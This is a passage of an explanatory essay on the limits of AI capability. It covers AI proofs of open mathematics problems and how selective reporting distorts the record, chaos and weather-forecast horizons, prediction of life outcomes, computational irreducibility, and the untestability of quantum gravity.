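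In their published conversation, Manyika suggested to Hassabis that not all of mathematics obviously has structure, and gave the distribution of prime numbers as an example. Hassabis replied that numbers probably contain "quite a lot" of structure, because people developed mathematics to describe the real world, which has structure. This argument is good for calculus but weaker for prime numbers, which people studied for two thousand years before finding much practical use for them.

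The primes themselves are a better answer to Manyika. They appear at irregular intervals, but the number of primes below a given limit is quite predictable. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and a standard formula estimates 78,628. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, would limit the error in such estimates, to at most about 550 for primes below a million. The number of heads in a million coin tosses typically differs from half a million by about 500, so if the hypothesis is true, the count of primes is roughly as close to its estimate as the count of heads is. Mathematicians can evidently state exact laws about objects that look random, and the irregularity of the primes doesn't show that theorems about them must be hard.

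Hassabis and Manyika also distinguish between proving conjectures and finding deeper patterns in mathematics. Hassabis thinks AI may be able to do both, but that finding patterns would take a different kind of system. Nearly all the evidence so far is about proving conjectures.

### From known answers to open problems

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems whose answers the problem-setters already know. The best score at its launch in July 2025 was about 5%. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The improvement is very large, though the two scores are not exactly comparable, because Epoch AI, the research organization that runs the test, corrected the set in between, and it now has 43 problems instead of 50. But even a perfect score would only show that a model can answer questions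 mathematicians have already answered.

Epoch's newer test uses 68 conjectures that were still unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about the hundreds of questions posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, chose conjectures from among them that seemed especially hard and interesting. Each solution had to be good enough to publish in a high-level journal if a person had produced it. The model gets one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, without human help or internet access. The attempt ends after $300 of computing or 72 hours, whichever comes first.

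Astra solved two of the 68 within those limits, and the four other models solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets, and it solved three more.

| Erdős problem | What Astra showed | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Numbers whose subsets all have different sums can be packed more tightly than Erdős thought | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
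| 74 | Networks that are close enough to two-colorable never need more than three colors | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | The sums of pairs from a large set of numbers involve more primes than earlier proofs guaranteed | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | A network with enough links contains every tree of a certain size | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Every fractional growth rate in a certain range occurs for some forbidden network | 1 of 3 | $617 |

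Problem 1 dates from 1931. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 have the property that every subset has a different sum. So do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that for n such numbers, the largest is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that the largest can be as small a fraction of 2ⁿ as one likes.

The main run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solution. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five problems. Much of this paid for Astra's 172 further attempts on 56 other conjectures, none of which it solved.

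Those failures are weaker evidence of a limit than they seem. If Astra has a one-in-three chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it will fail three times in a row about 30% of the time. People and AI systems had also solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Astra never solved 12 of those 17, despite trying each at least once. Many of the new solutions came from a single OpenAI release.

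### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts, mostly written by an unreleased model. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant, in 372 groups. These figures don't give the model's success rate, because a group can contain several results and the model may also have solved problems that OpenAI thought too minor to publish.

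OpenAI says that an average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its premium service. It also told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, replied that people should treat this as unverified until others can use the model, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

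The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. It also revised 14 others, according to a Retraction Watch count reported in Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. By late November about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. In Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but few people have had time to read the rest closely, and some experts found the papers they tried to read unintelligible.

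### Navier–Stokes and the other prize problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven problems. By mid-2026 mathematicians had solved only one. One of the others is about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u + ∇p − νΔu = f.

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction), and f is any outside force. The question is whether a smooth flow can blow up, meaning that its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. A simpler equation shows how this could happen. If a quantity starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its own square, it equals 1/(1 − t) after t seconds. It reaches 10 after 0.9 seconds and becomes infinite after one second. In a fluid, viscosity counteracts this kind of growth.

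On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that a blow-up can happen when a smooth outside force acts on a fluid at rest. The official problem allows such a force in the versions that ask for a blow-up. One can find the force that would produce almost any motion u by putting u into the left side of the equation. It is hard to choose a motion that reaches infinite speed while the force stays smooth, because enormous terms on the left side must then cancel almost perfectly.

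OpenAI first tried all six remaining Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown says in The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), "We didn't expect it to solve any." When the model solved a related problem about fluids without friction, OpenAI moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says that a group of about 10,000 agents found the proof after 88 hours. The work on Navier–Stokes used about 130 billion output tokens. Astra then took 17 hours to write and check a Lean version of the proof.

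Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his colleagues showed that the Lean proof does not match the published paper, though the mismatch is probably not fatal. In Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen says he thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. As of September, the Clay Institute had not accepted the result.

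Two more prize problems have since seen claims of progress:

- OpenAI says its model proved half of the Yang–Mills problem, which asks whether the equations behind much of particle physics define a consistent theory. On 10 November five outside physicists, whom OpenAI had chosen, said they were satisfied that the Lean code addresses the right question. The other half, about why the theory has no massless particles, remains open.
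- On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude. James Maynard of Oxford was 98 or 99% sure that it was correct.

On 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also announced a proof that a fluid can blow up with no outside force, a question OpenAI's September proof had left open. Part of the numerical evidence for the new proof was still unpublished when Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) reported on it.

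The reports differ on how thoroughly the Riemann proof has been checked. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* says specialists in computer-checked mathematics have certified it. The newspaper's other article says nobody outside Alpöge's team has yet reported confirming that the Lean statement matches the actual hypothesis. Until someone publicly confirms the match, the claim deserves considerable confidence but not certainty.

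### How the solved problems differ from the rest

Many of AI's successes combine methods that people had already published. In August, Astra proved that some groups (algebraic systems that describe symmetry) are not "sofic", meaning that finite systems cannot approximate them in a certain way. The key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* attributes the result to "superhuman patience for assembling puzzle pieces" rather than a profound leap.

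The Navier–Stokes proof also builds heavily on earlier work. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had constructed flows from infinitely many layers that are each well behaved alone but blow up together. However, the force needed to drive these flows was not smooth. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), the remaining task was to build a similar layered flow with a smooth force.

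Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the Yang–Mills problem, sees the same pattern there. The new proof covers half of the problem and builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Witten says in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* that ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s. He knows of no comparable starting point for the other half, and guesses that a solution is "pretty far off".

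If AI could only combine known methods, it would stall once it had used up the useful combinations. But it is hard to tell in advance which problems need a new theory. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed. People may call for a new theory only because they haven't found that change. There is also no sharp line between combining methods and inventing them. In May an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. The model used a branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem, and Quanta Magazine reports that related techniques solved other important problems within days.

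Proof length has not been much of an obstacle. The Navier–Stokes paper is 166 pages long. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (Cook, 2026) estimates that people would need 132,800 hours to put the proof into Lean, based on a guess that research papers take 20 times as much work per page as textbooks. The Yang–Mills proof is 1,147 pages long, and its Lean version runs to about a million lines. Proofs of this size are far beyond what most mathematicians would attempt, but tiny compared with the longest proofs that logic allows.

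### How selection distorts the record

In a 2026 lecture that Adamczewski and Bloom quote, the mathematician Terence Tao complained that "successes are announced and failures are not." When OpenAI announced ten results by Astra in August, Brown acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success. eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* noted that OpenAI had not disclosed how many. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems that its later model failed to solve in the October evaluation. The company says there are thousands of them. Unlike the total, a list would show whether the failures cluster in particular subjects.

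Some problems are also easier than the word "open" suggests. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Bloom explained that his website calls a problem open when he doesn't know of a solution, and that GPT-5 had found solutions already in the literature. Many of the Erdős problems that AI later solved were obscure, and people had hardly tried them. Bloom chose the 68 partly to avoid such problems.

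Selection can also make AI look worse. An open problem is one that people have failed to solve, so a model that matched the best mathematicians in everything they can do might still score close to zero. The remaining problems also get harder on average as AI solves the easier ones. Suppose each new model solves 30% of what remains from a set of 100 problems. The first four models would add about 30, 21, 15 and 10 solutions. Someone who only counted solutions would conclude that AI progress was slowing, even though each model solved the same share of an increasingly difficult set.

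### What a ceiling would look like

The clearest sign of a ceiling would be if several generations of models solved no new problems from a fixed set, despite much larger budgets and with every failure counted. The models might still become more reliable on problems they could already solve, as Astra is on problem 74. The evidence would be stronger if different companies' models, trained in different ways, all got stuck on the same problems.

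A score that levels off below 100% isn't enough to show that mathematics has too little learnable structure. In another Epoch test, FrontierMath: Open Problems, a model usually has to find a particular object, such as a network with certain properties. Epoch estimates that 10 to 40% of the 50 problems have no solution of the required kind, so even a perfect model might solve only 30 of them. The Erdős set mostly avoids this difficulty because a model can disprove a conjecture instead of proving it.

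The Erdős results so far show no sign of a ceiling. Four of Astra's successes cost more than $300, and other solvers found answers to 12 more problems within about two months. Larger budgets should also become easier to afford. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold each year. At that rate, the attempts on the Erdős set, which cost $220,000, would cost about $860 four years later. But two months is a short record, and 51 of the conjectures were still open at the end of October.

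If models did get stuck, it would be hard to tell whether the problems had no short proofs or the models were bad at finding them. If a later model or a person found a short proof, that would show the earlier models had missed it, but no number of failures can show that a short proof doesn't exist.

AI might also keep proving what people ask it to prove without finding many questions worth asking. Hassabis considers asking the right question the hardest part of science, and the Erdős test doesn't measure that skill, because Erdős and his colleagues supplied the questions. The October manuscripts may contain some evidence on this. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some questions in them were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they suspected the model, rather than anyone at OpenAI, had posed them. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about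 this.

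## Chaos and the limits of prediction

Unlike mathematicians, who know exactly what problem they are working on, weather forecasters never know the exact state of the atmosphere. In a chaotic system, small errors about the current state grow exponentially and can become large errors in the forecast, which is why Hassabis named chaos as a possible exception to his conjecture.

### How far ahead anyone can predict

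Suppose a forecaster starts with an error ε, and each step multiplies it by g. After n steps the error is ε·gⁿ. The forecast becomes useless when this reaches δ, the largest error the forecaster can tolerate. Setting ε·gⁿ equal to δ and taking logarithms gives

n = ln(δ/ε) / ln g.

This number of steps is the prediction horizon. Because ε is inside a logarithm, every tenfold improvement in measurement adds the same number of steps.

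*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) analyzes an idealized pinball table on which the player wants to keep a ball bouncing between three round disks. The disks have radius R = 2 cm, the gaps between them are L = 5 cm wide, and the ball never slows down. If the ball arrives off course by a small distance x, it hits the curved disk at a point where the angle of the surface differs by at least x/R, and the bounce changes the ball's direction by twice that difference. After crossing the next gap, the ball is at least 2L/R = 5 times as far off course. Once the error reaches about 2 cm, the ball may miss the next disk.

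| Error in the starting position | Bounces until the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 mm | about 2 |
| 0.1 mm | about 3 |
| 0.001 mm | about 6 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ m (an atom) | about 12 |
| 10⁻¹⁷ m | about 22 |

Measuring a thousand times more precisely adds ln 1000 / ln 5 ≈ 4.3 bounces.

Heninger stops at 12 bounces because he thinks quantum mechanics makes it impossible to position the ball more precisely than the width of an atom. This limit is too strict for something as heavy as a pinball. For an 80-gram ball moving at a meter per second, the uncertainty principle allows a precision of around 10⁻¹⁷ m, which gives the last row of the table. His conclusion still holds, because ten million times the precision adds only ten more predictable bounces.

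A more intelligent player faces the same limit, because the growth factor depends on the disks and the laws of motion are already known. Two starting positions that the player can't tell apart will lead to different places after enough bounces. Since the player has the same information in both cases, any method must predict the same result for both and be wrong about at least one. Intelligence can still help someone design a better camera, which would measure the starting position more precisely.

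Even perfect measurements of a billiard table wouldn't be enough to predict the balls' paths, because nothing is fully isolated. *The Structure of Opacity* (2025), an essay on what a superintelligence could not answer, cites the physicist Michael Berry's calculations that the gravity of people standing nearby makes the paths of ideal balls uncertain after six or seven collisions. For molecules in a gas, the gravity of a single electron at the edge of the observable universe has the same effect after about fifty collisions.

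### Acting without a forecast

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues more generally that intelligence is much less useful when an agent can't plan around its predictions. It says that even an AI with unlimited thinking power, if it still had to obey the laws of physics, would have little advantage over people at tasks that are too easy, such as tic-tac-toe, or at tasks that nobody can do well, which include most long-range predictions about chaotic systems. Single neurons can behave chaotically, so some human behavior may be unpredictable too, which would make it harder for an AI to manipulate people precisely over long periods.

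They are right about the predictions, but an agent can often manage without them, for example by choosing a plan with no unpredictable steps. Heninger describes how professional pinball players catch the ball on a flipper, then aim for a ramp that scores well and returns the ball to them. People have also made a great deal of progress in a world full of chaos. Neither essay shows that people have already found most of what is predictable, which would be necessary to show that there is little room above human ability. But avoiding chaos doesn't help someone who needs the unpredictable fact itself. The organizer of an outdoor concert six weeks away can rent a tent but can't find out whether it will rain.

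An agent may also be able to control a system it can't forecast. Suppose a player could nudge the pinball to within 0.1 mm of its planned course before every bounce. The error would grow to about 0.5 mm by the next bounce, but the next nudge would remove most of it, so errors would never accumulate. Each nudge could be tiny because chaos amplifies its effect. If the player stopped, though, the ball would be out of control after about three bounces. Control therefore works well for machines and laboratory equipment, which someone can keep measuring and correcting. It works poorly for the atmosphere, which nobody can measure and push everywhere at once, and for people, who may notice the pushing and resist.

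*Dual Computational Horizons* (Ganguly, 2025) applies the prediction-horizon formula to AI systems and suggests that language models may drift during long chains of reasoning for a similar reason. The paper calls this illustrative and offers no experiment. Correction also weakens the claim, because a system that checks its intermediate steps can fix a mistake before it spreads.

Finally, an agent can predict averages instead of individual paths. A computer can simulate a million pinball games and estimate how often the ball escapes within ten bounces, even though nobody can say where a particular ball will be after 50. Heninger and Johnson accept that this works for simple chaotic systems, but point out that in others the averages change unpredictably or depend on how the system started, so collecting more statistics may not help.

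They also suggest that chaos in the brain could make general AI harder to build by making brains harder to copy. This argument is convincing only if the copy has to think exactly what a particular person would have thought. Chaotic details have unpredictable effects, so they can't explain why someone is reliably good at chess or engineering. If a brain needs some unpredictability, a random number generator could probably supply it in an AI.

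### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

Weather is a good test of these ideas because forecasters can check their predictions every day. The traditional limit for detailed forecasts is about two weeks. It goes back to Jule Charney and colleagues, who found in 1966 that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days.

In 1969 Edward Lorenz gave a reason to think better measurement could not extend the limit indefinitely. Small features such as gusts change faster than large ones such as storms, so errors in them also grow faster. Suppose an error takes four days to spread from features 500 km across to features twice that size, two days to spread from 250 km to 500 km, one day from 125 km to 250 km, and so on. Even an infinitely small error would then reach the largest features within 4 + 2 + 1 + ½ + ... = 8 days. If Lorenz was right, improvements in weather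 measurement eventually add almost nothing to how far ahead we can forecast, whereas in pinball a better measurement always lets us predict a few more bounces.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs one of the leading forecasting systems. A presentation at an ECMWF workshop estimated that the limit for useful forecasts was 13 days, while the centre's physics-based system reached 7. A perfect model starting from the same measurements would have reached 8.5 days, and also cutting the starting errors to about a tenth would have extended that to 13.

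AI models have used some of this room for improvement. They learn from about 40 years of reconstructed past weather to predict the atmosphere a few hours ahead, then use each prediction as the starting point for the next. ECMWF put a set of 51 such forecasts into daily use in July 2025, and they beat physics-based forecasts by up to 20% on many measures (ECMWF, 2025). The centre's physics-based forecasts had been improving too. Its forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns gained 1.1 days of lead time between 2002 and 2018, according to the ECMWF workshop presentation. ECMWF upgraded both its AI and physics-based systems on 12 May 2026, and says the new AI model predicts waves and snow cover better than the new physics-based one (ECMWF, 2026).

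Neural networks can forecast the weather from data alone, which was once thought hopeless. One estimate was that it would require 10³⁰ years of past weather. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains part of why that estimate was wrong. It assumed that a forecaster would search for a past day almost identical to today, but neural networks learn relationships that also apply to days unlike any in the record. The training data also leave out the small, fast features whose errors grow most quickly. A network can learn the average effect of these features without tracking them.

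The researchers tested this on Pangu-Weather, a weather model with versions that forecast in steps of different lengths. The version with 24-hour steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. In the one-hour version, small errors grew much faster, as Lorenz would have expected, and forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. But the one-hour version also feeds its own errors back into itself 24 times as often, which could explain some of the difference. Better evidence came from a small artificial system, where networks trained on every variable predicted the large-scale ones about seven times worse than networks trained on coarser data. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) confirms that four recent AI models don't reproduce the rapid early growth of very small errors, but treats this as a defect to fix.

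### Whether the limit is longer than two weeks

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenged the limit. They ran DeepMind's GraphCast model from 732 starting times in 2020 and compared each forecast with what had happened. They calculated how to alter the starting state to reduce the error, and repeated this many times over longer and longer periods. The altered starting states cut the error at ten days by 86%. In a smaller set of 61 forecasts, some skill lasted for 33 days. On average, the alterations were no larger than ordinary errors in estimating the state of the atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim argued that if such small changes could extend forecasting skill to a month, the atmosphere was probably predictable for at least that long.

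Nobody can use this method for real forecasts, because it requires knowing the outcome. It also doesn't show whether the altered starting conditions were closer to the truth or only made up for GraphCast's faults. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting conditions to Pangu-Weather, Pangu-Weather's error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast, so much of the improvement was evidently specific to GraphCast.

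Vonich and Hakim (November 2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, kept the starting states fixed and adjusted the model for each forecast instead. This cut the error over ten days by 76%, compared with 79% for adjusting the starting states. Because two different corrections fitted the same weather almost equally well, a good fit doesn't show that either one is right. A separate adjustment for each day cut the error by 87%, but the extra freedom made it easier to fit the peculiarities of one known outcome. The researchers now say they are less sure the 30-day result shows a longer limit. Two weeks remains the best estimate of the limit for detailed forecasts, although nobody has proved it for the real atmosphere.

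Further ahead, forecasters predict averages, such as the chance that a week will be unusually warm. ECMWF runs a public contest that compares AI forecasts three and four weeks ahead with climatology, a forecast based only on what is normal for the time of year. Talib, Loegel and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Weather Quest*, report that of the 74 models entered, five beat climatology at both ranges in autumn 2025 and seven did so the following winter. The leading model used machine learning to correct ECMWF's physics-based forecasts. The best model trained only on data clearly beat those forecasts for rain, but not for temperature or pressure. ECMWF (2026) says that more models beat climatology over the contest's first year.

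Running a short-range model for longer often fails for reasons unrelated to the atmosphere. *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?* (Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) ran nine AI models for a simulated year, and some became unstable, drifted away from realistic weather or lost the seasons. *S2S-JEPA* (Dong and Mengaldo, 2026) instead trained a model to predict only the slowly changing parts of the weather. The model beat ECMWF's physics-based forecasts on several measures five to six weeks ahead. *Long-Range Distillation* (2025) trained a model to predict weeks ahead in a single step, using more than 10,000 years of weather generated by another AI model. Its forecasts improved as the researchers added more of this data. More computation can still improve forecasts of average conditions, even if it can't predict whether it will rain on a particular night.

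### Predicting people's lives

Social scientists have no equations for a person's life and far fewer measurements than weather forecasters. The best-known test of what they can predict is the Fragile Families Challenge, which the sociologist Matthew Salganik and his colleagues published in 2020. They gave 160 teams data on 4,242 American families, with nearly 13,000 variables covering the first nine years of a child's life. The teams also saw six outcomes at age 15 for half of the families, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted, and had to predict the same outcomes for the other half.

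The best predictions explained about 20% of the variation in grades and material hardship, and about 5% of the variation in the other four outcomes. Explaining 20% of the variation reduces the typical error by only about 11% compared with predicting the average for everyone. A simple statistical model with four variables did almost as well. The errors depended much more on the family than on the method, so very different techniques tended to fail on the same families.

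Later researchers had more data and newer models. In 2023 Germans Savcisens and colleagues introduced life2vec, which uses the same type of neural network as language models and was trained on the health and employment records of millions of Danes. When tested on equal numbers of people who died within four years and people who survived, it classified about 78% correctly. In the population, far fewer people die than survive. If 2% died and the model classified 78% of each group correctly, only about one in 15 of the deaths it predicted would occur.

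Poor predictions can have several causes. The surveys may have left out a relevant variable, such as whether a child had a supportive teacher. About 2,000 families may be too few examples for finding patterns among 13,000 variables. Or the outcome may depend on later chance events, such as a car accident at age 14, which no survey at age nine could reveal. In 2024 Ian Lundberg, Salganik and others interviewed 40 of the families and found both circumstances that the survey had missed and important events that happened after it.

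Researchers can separate these causes by adding information and seeing whether the error falls. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed about 1,000 Americans for two hours each, then had a language model use each interview to answer survey questions as that person would. The model matched people's answers 85% as well as they matched their own answers two weeks later. When it had only basic facts such as age and sex, the figure was about 71%, so the interviews supplied missing variables. This measure also allows for inconsistency in people's answers that no model could be expected to predict. But survey answers are much easier to predict than evictions, and a similar experiment on life outcomes would take years.

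Forecasts about people can also change how those people behave. *The Structure of Opacity* points out that a market forecast can move the market, unlike a weather forecast, which doesn't affect the weather. A better model doesn't remove this problem, and may make it worse if more people act on its predictions.

### Processes with no shortcut

Even someone who knows a process's starting state and rules exactly may have to run every step to learn the result. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls such a process computationally irreducible. His examples include rule 30, the cellular automaton that Finzi and colleagues used in their experiments. In 2019, nobody knew how to find the color of rule 30's middle cell after a billion steps, starting from a single black cell, without running the steps in between. Wolfram offered $10,000 that year for settling whether the work must grow at least in proportion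 to the number of steps.

A chaotic process can have a shortcut. One example starts with a number between 0 and 1, then repeatedly doubles it and drops the whole-number part. The process is chaotic because any error doubles at each step. But in binary, each step only deletes the first digit after the point, so the result after a billion steps is the starting number with its first billion digits after the point removed. A forecaster who can't predict this process doesn't know enough digits of the starting number, whereas a forecaster of rule 30 has all the information but lacks a faster method.

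A computer that runs an irreducible process twice as fast therefore gets twice as far in the same time. But a faster computer doesn't help predict a chaotic process when measurement is the bottleneck, and in the pinball game, doubling the precision of the measurements extends the prediction by less than half a bounce.

It is usually hard to tell whether a process is irreducible, because failing to find a shortcut doesn't prove that none exists. *The Structure of Opacity* gives chess as a likely example of an irreducible process. A DeepMind network with 270 million parameters, trained on a leading chess program's evaluations of positions, reached grandmaster level at fast chess without looking ahead, but it remained weaker than that program. This is weak evidence that chess is irreducible, because the network already replaced a great deal of search and a larger one might replace more.

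The essay also suggests that scientists sometimes have to observe a drug's effect on a whole body because they can't deduce it. That may be true, but they would also need trials if they had too few measurements of the body, so the need for trials doesn't show that biology is irreducible. Even when no one can shortcut the full process, some of its features may be easy to calculate. For example, an engineer can calculate the pressure of a gas without tracking its molecules.

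## Fundamental physics, where evidence is scarce

Physicists can't test most predictions of a proposed law of quantum gravity, because no instrument can create the conditions in which rival laws would clearly disagree. Cowen used quantum gravity as his example of a universe that may not be legible, but the lack of evidence would explain the slow progress equally well.

### Why gravity has no accepted quantum theory

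In general relativity, matter and energy curve spacetime, and falling objects follow the curves. In quantum mechanics, an object can be in a superposition, a combination of states such as being in one place and being in another. If a heavy ball is in a superposition of two places, spacetime should presumably curve in two ways at once, and general relativity has no rule for that.

The standard way to look for a rule is to start from a flat, fixed spacetime and treat gravity as small ripples in it. Physicists call the smallest possible ripples gravitons. They calculate the outcome of a collision as a sum of terms, starting with the simplest process and adding more complicated ones. Each round of corrections is smaller than the last by a factor of roughly

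(E/E_P)²,

where E is the energy of the collision and E_P is the Planck energy, about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ GeV. One GeV is roughly the energy contained in the mass of a hydrogen atom.

Many of the corrections are infinite because they add up ripples of every wavelength, however short. Electromagnetism has infinities too, but physicists can absorb them into two numbers they already measure, the electron's mass and charge. With gravity, later rounds of corrections keep producing new kinds of infinity, and each kind requires another measured number. According to *Quantum-Corrected and Hairy Black Holes via Analogue Gravity* (2026), the infinities in the first round cancel in empty space, and the first one that remains appears in the second round. Physicists can ignore the later rounds far below the Planck energy, but near it every round matters, so they would need infinitely many measurements before they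 could predict anything.

*An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) summarizes progress on the two best-known alternatives. String theory replaces collisions between points with the splitting and joining of tiny strings, and it reproduces general relativity over long distances. But its usual calculations also sum corrections, which doesn't define the theory completely. Loop quantum gravity starts with a quantum description of space itself. Its supporters still have to show that its results don't depend on how one slices spacetime into moments, and that Einstein's equations follow from it at large scales.

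A successful theory has to agree with general relativity about planets and with quantum mechanics about atoms. It also has to give finite probabilities at the Planck energy after a finite number of measurements. Physicists expect it to explain the entropy of a black hole, which Jacob Bekenstein and Stephen Hawking worked out as a quarter of the hole's surface area in Planck units. Even then, an experiment would have to confirm a new prediction to show that the theory is true of our universe.

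### A gap of fifteen powers of ten

The Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometer ring, collides protons at about 1.4 × 10⁴ GeV. The Planck energy is almost 10¹⁵ times higher.

| Collision | Energy in GeV | Rough size of quantum-gravity effects |
|---|---|---|
| Two protons at the LHC | 1.4 × 10⁴ | 10⁻³⁰ |
| Two protons at the LHC's proposed successor | 8.5 × 10⁴ | 5 × 10⁻²⁹ |
| The most energetic cosmic ray on record and a proton in the air | 8 × 10⁵ | 4 × 10⁻²⁷ |
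| Two particles at the Planck energy | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 1 |

*Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, 2026) states that particle physicists' best predictions agree with experiment to 14 decimal places. At the LHC, quantum gravity would make a difference at about the 30th decimal place.

Economist Writing Every Day's *Will LLMs get us the Missing Data for Solving Physics?* quotes physicist Brian Greene as saying that a direct test of string theory would take an accelerator the size of a galaxy. With magnets of the same strength, a ring's energy grows in proportion to its size, so an LHC scaled up for this test would be about 2,400 light-years around. Protons also lose energy as they turn, so a working machine would have to be much bigger.

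The gap leads directly to underdetermination. Any serious theory of quantum gravity reproduces general relativity at low energies, so two theories can disagree completely at the Planck energy and differ by only one part in 10³⁰ at the LHC. Black holes offer another example. *Probing black holes extremality bounds with non-extensive entropies* (2026) notes that string theory and loop quantum gravity both lead to a corrected entropy of the form

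S = S_BH − β ln S_BH,

where S_BH is Bekenstein and Hawking's value and β is a small number. A precise measurement of β might favor one theory over the other. But for a black hole as heavy as the sun, S_BH is about 10⁷⁷ and its logarithm is only about 177. If β were 1, the correction would change the entropy by two parts in 10⁷⁵, and nobody has yet measured the entropy of any black hole directly.

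*The Verifier and Nature* argues that AI will stall in fundamental physics because it can produce more theories than any committee, but nobody can test them. This is too pessimistic about theoretical work. A more capable system could show that some theories are inconsistent, or find that one predicts an unexpected effect at energies experimenters can reach. But if several theories survived these checks, more intelligence would not help to choose between them.

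### The string landscape

String theory has an underdetermination problem of its own. It requires six or seven extra dimensions of space, which must be curled up too small to notice. Each stable way of curling them up is a vacuum, with its own particles, forces and cosmological constant (the energy density of empty space). Physicists call the collection of vacuums the landscape and often put its size at 10⁵⁰⁰. A number that large arises easily, since a shape with 500 independent settings, each with ten possible values, has 10⁵⁰⁰ combinations.

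The observed cosmological constant is only about 10⁻¹²⁰ in Planck units. If the 10⁵⁰⁰ vacuums were spread evenly over the possible values, about 10³⁸⁰ of them would have a constant that small. The Standard Model, physicists' theory of the known particles, has 19 adjustable numbers. Matching each to three digits would cut the total by another factor of 10⁵⁷, leaving about 10³²³. On these simple assumptions, we could not identify our vacuum from the data we have, even if string theory were correct.

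Finding a single vacuum that fits may also be hard. Suppose the energy of empty space starts at −100, and six switches can add 12, 19, 27, 35, 46 and 58. Only turning on 19, 35 and 46 brings the total to exactly zero. Six switches have just 64 combinations, but 400 would have more than 10¹²⁰. In 2006, Denef and Douglas proved in *Computational complexity of the landscape I* that finding a small enough cosmological constant in a simplified model of the landscape is NP-complete. They concluded that physicists might find compelling evidence that some string vacuum describes our universe and still never be able to identify it.

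String theory could still be testable. Denef and Douglas compare it to the theory of spin glasses, which physicists test without finding each glass's lowest-energy state. Experimenters might also refute string theory by discovering something that no string vacuum allows.

The proof also concerns only the worst case. *Fast optimization algorithms and the cosmological constant* (2017) used better search methods on a different simplified model and found a cosmological constant around 10⁻¹²⁰ in a randomly generated landscape with a billion fields. It also points out that observers in such a model could measure the state of each field around them, without having to solve the search problem.

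Halverson and Ruehle (2018), in *Computational complexity of vacua and near-vacua in field and string theory*, found that near-vacuums are easy to find even though true vacuums are hard to find. In a near-vacuum, the fields have almost settled but are still changing slowly. The result could matter if our universe is in a near-vacuum, in which case the energy of empty space would change over time.

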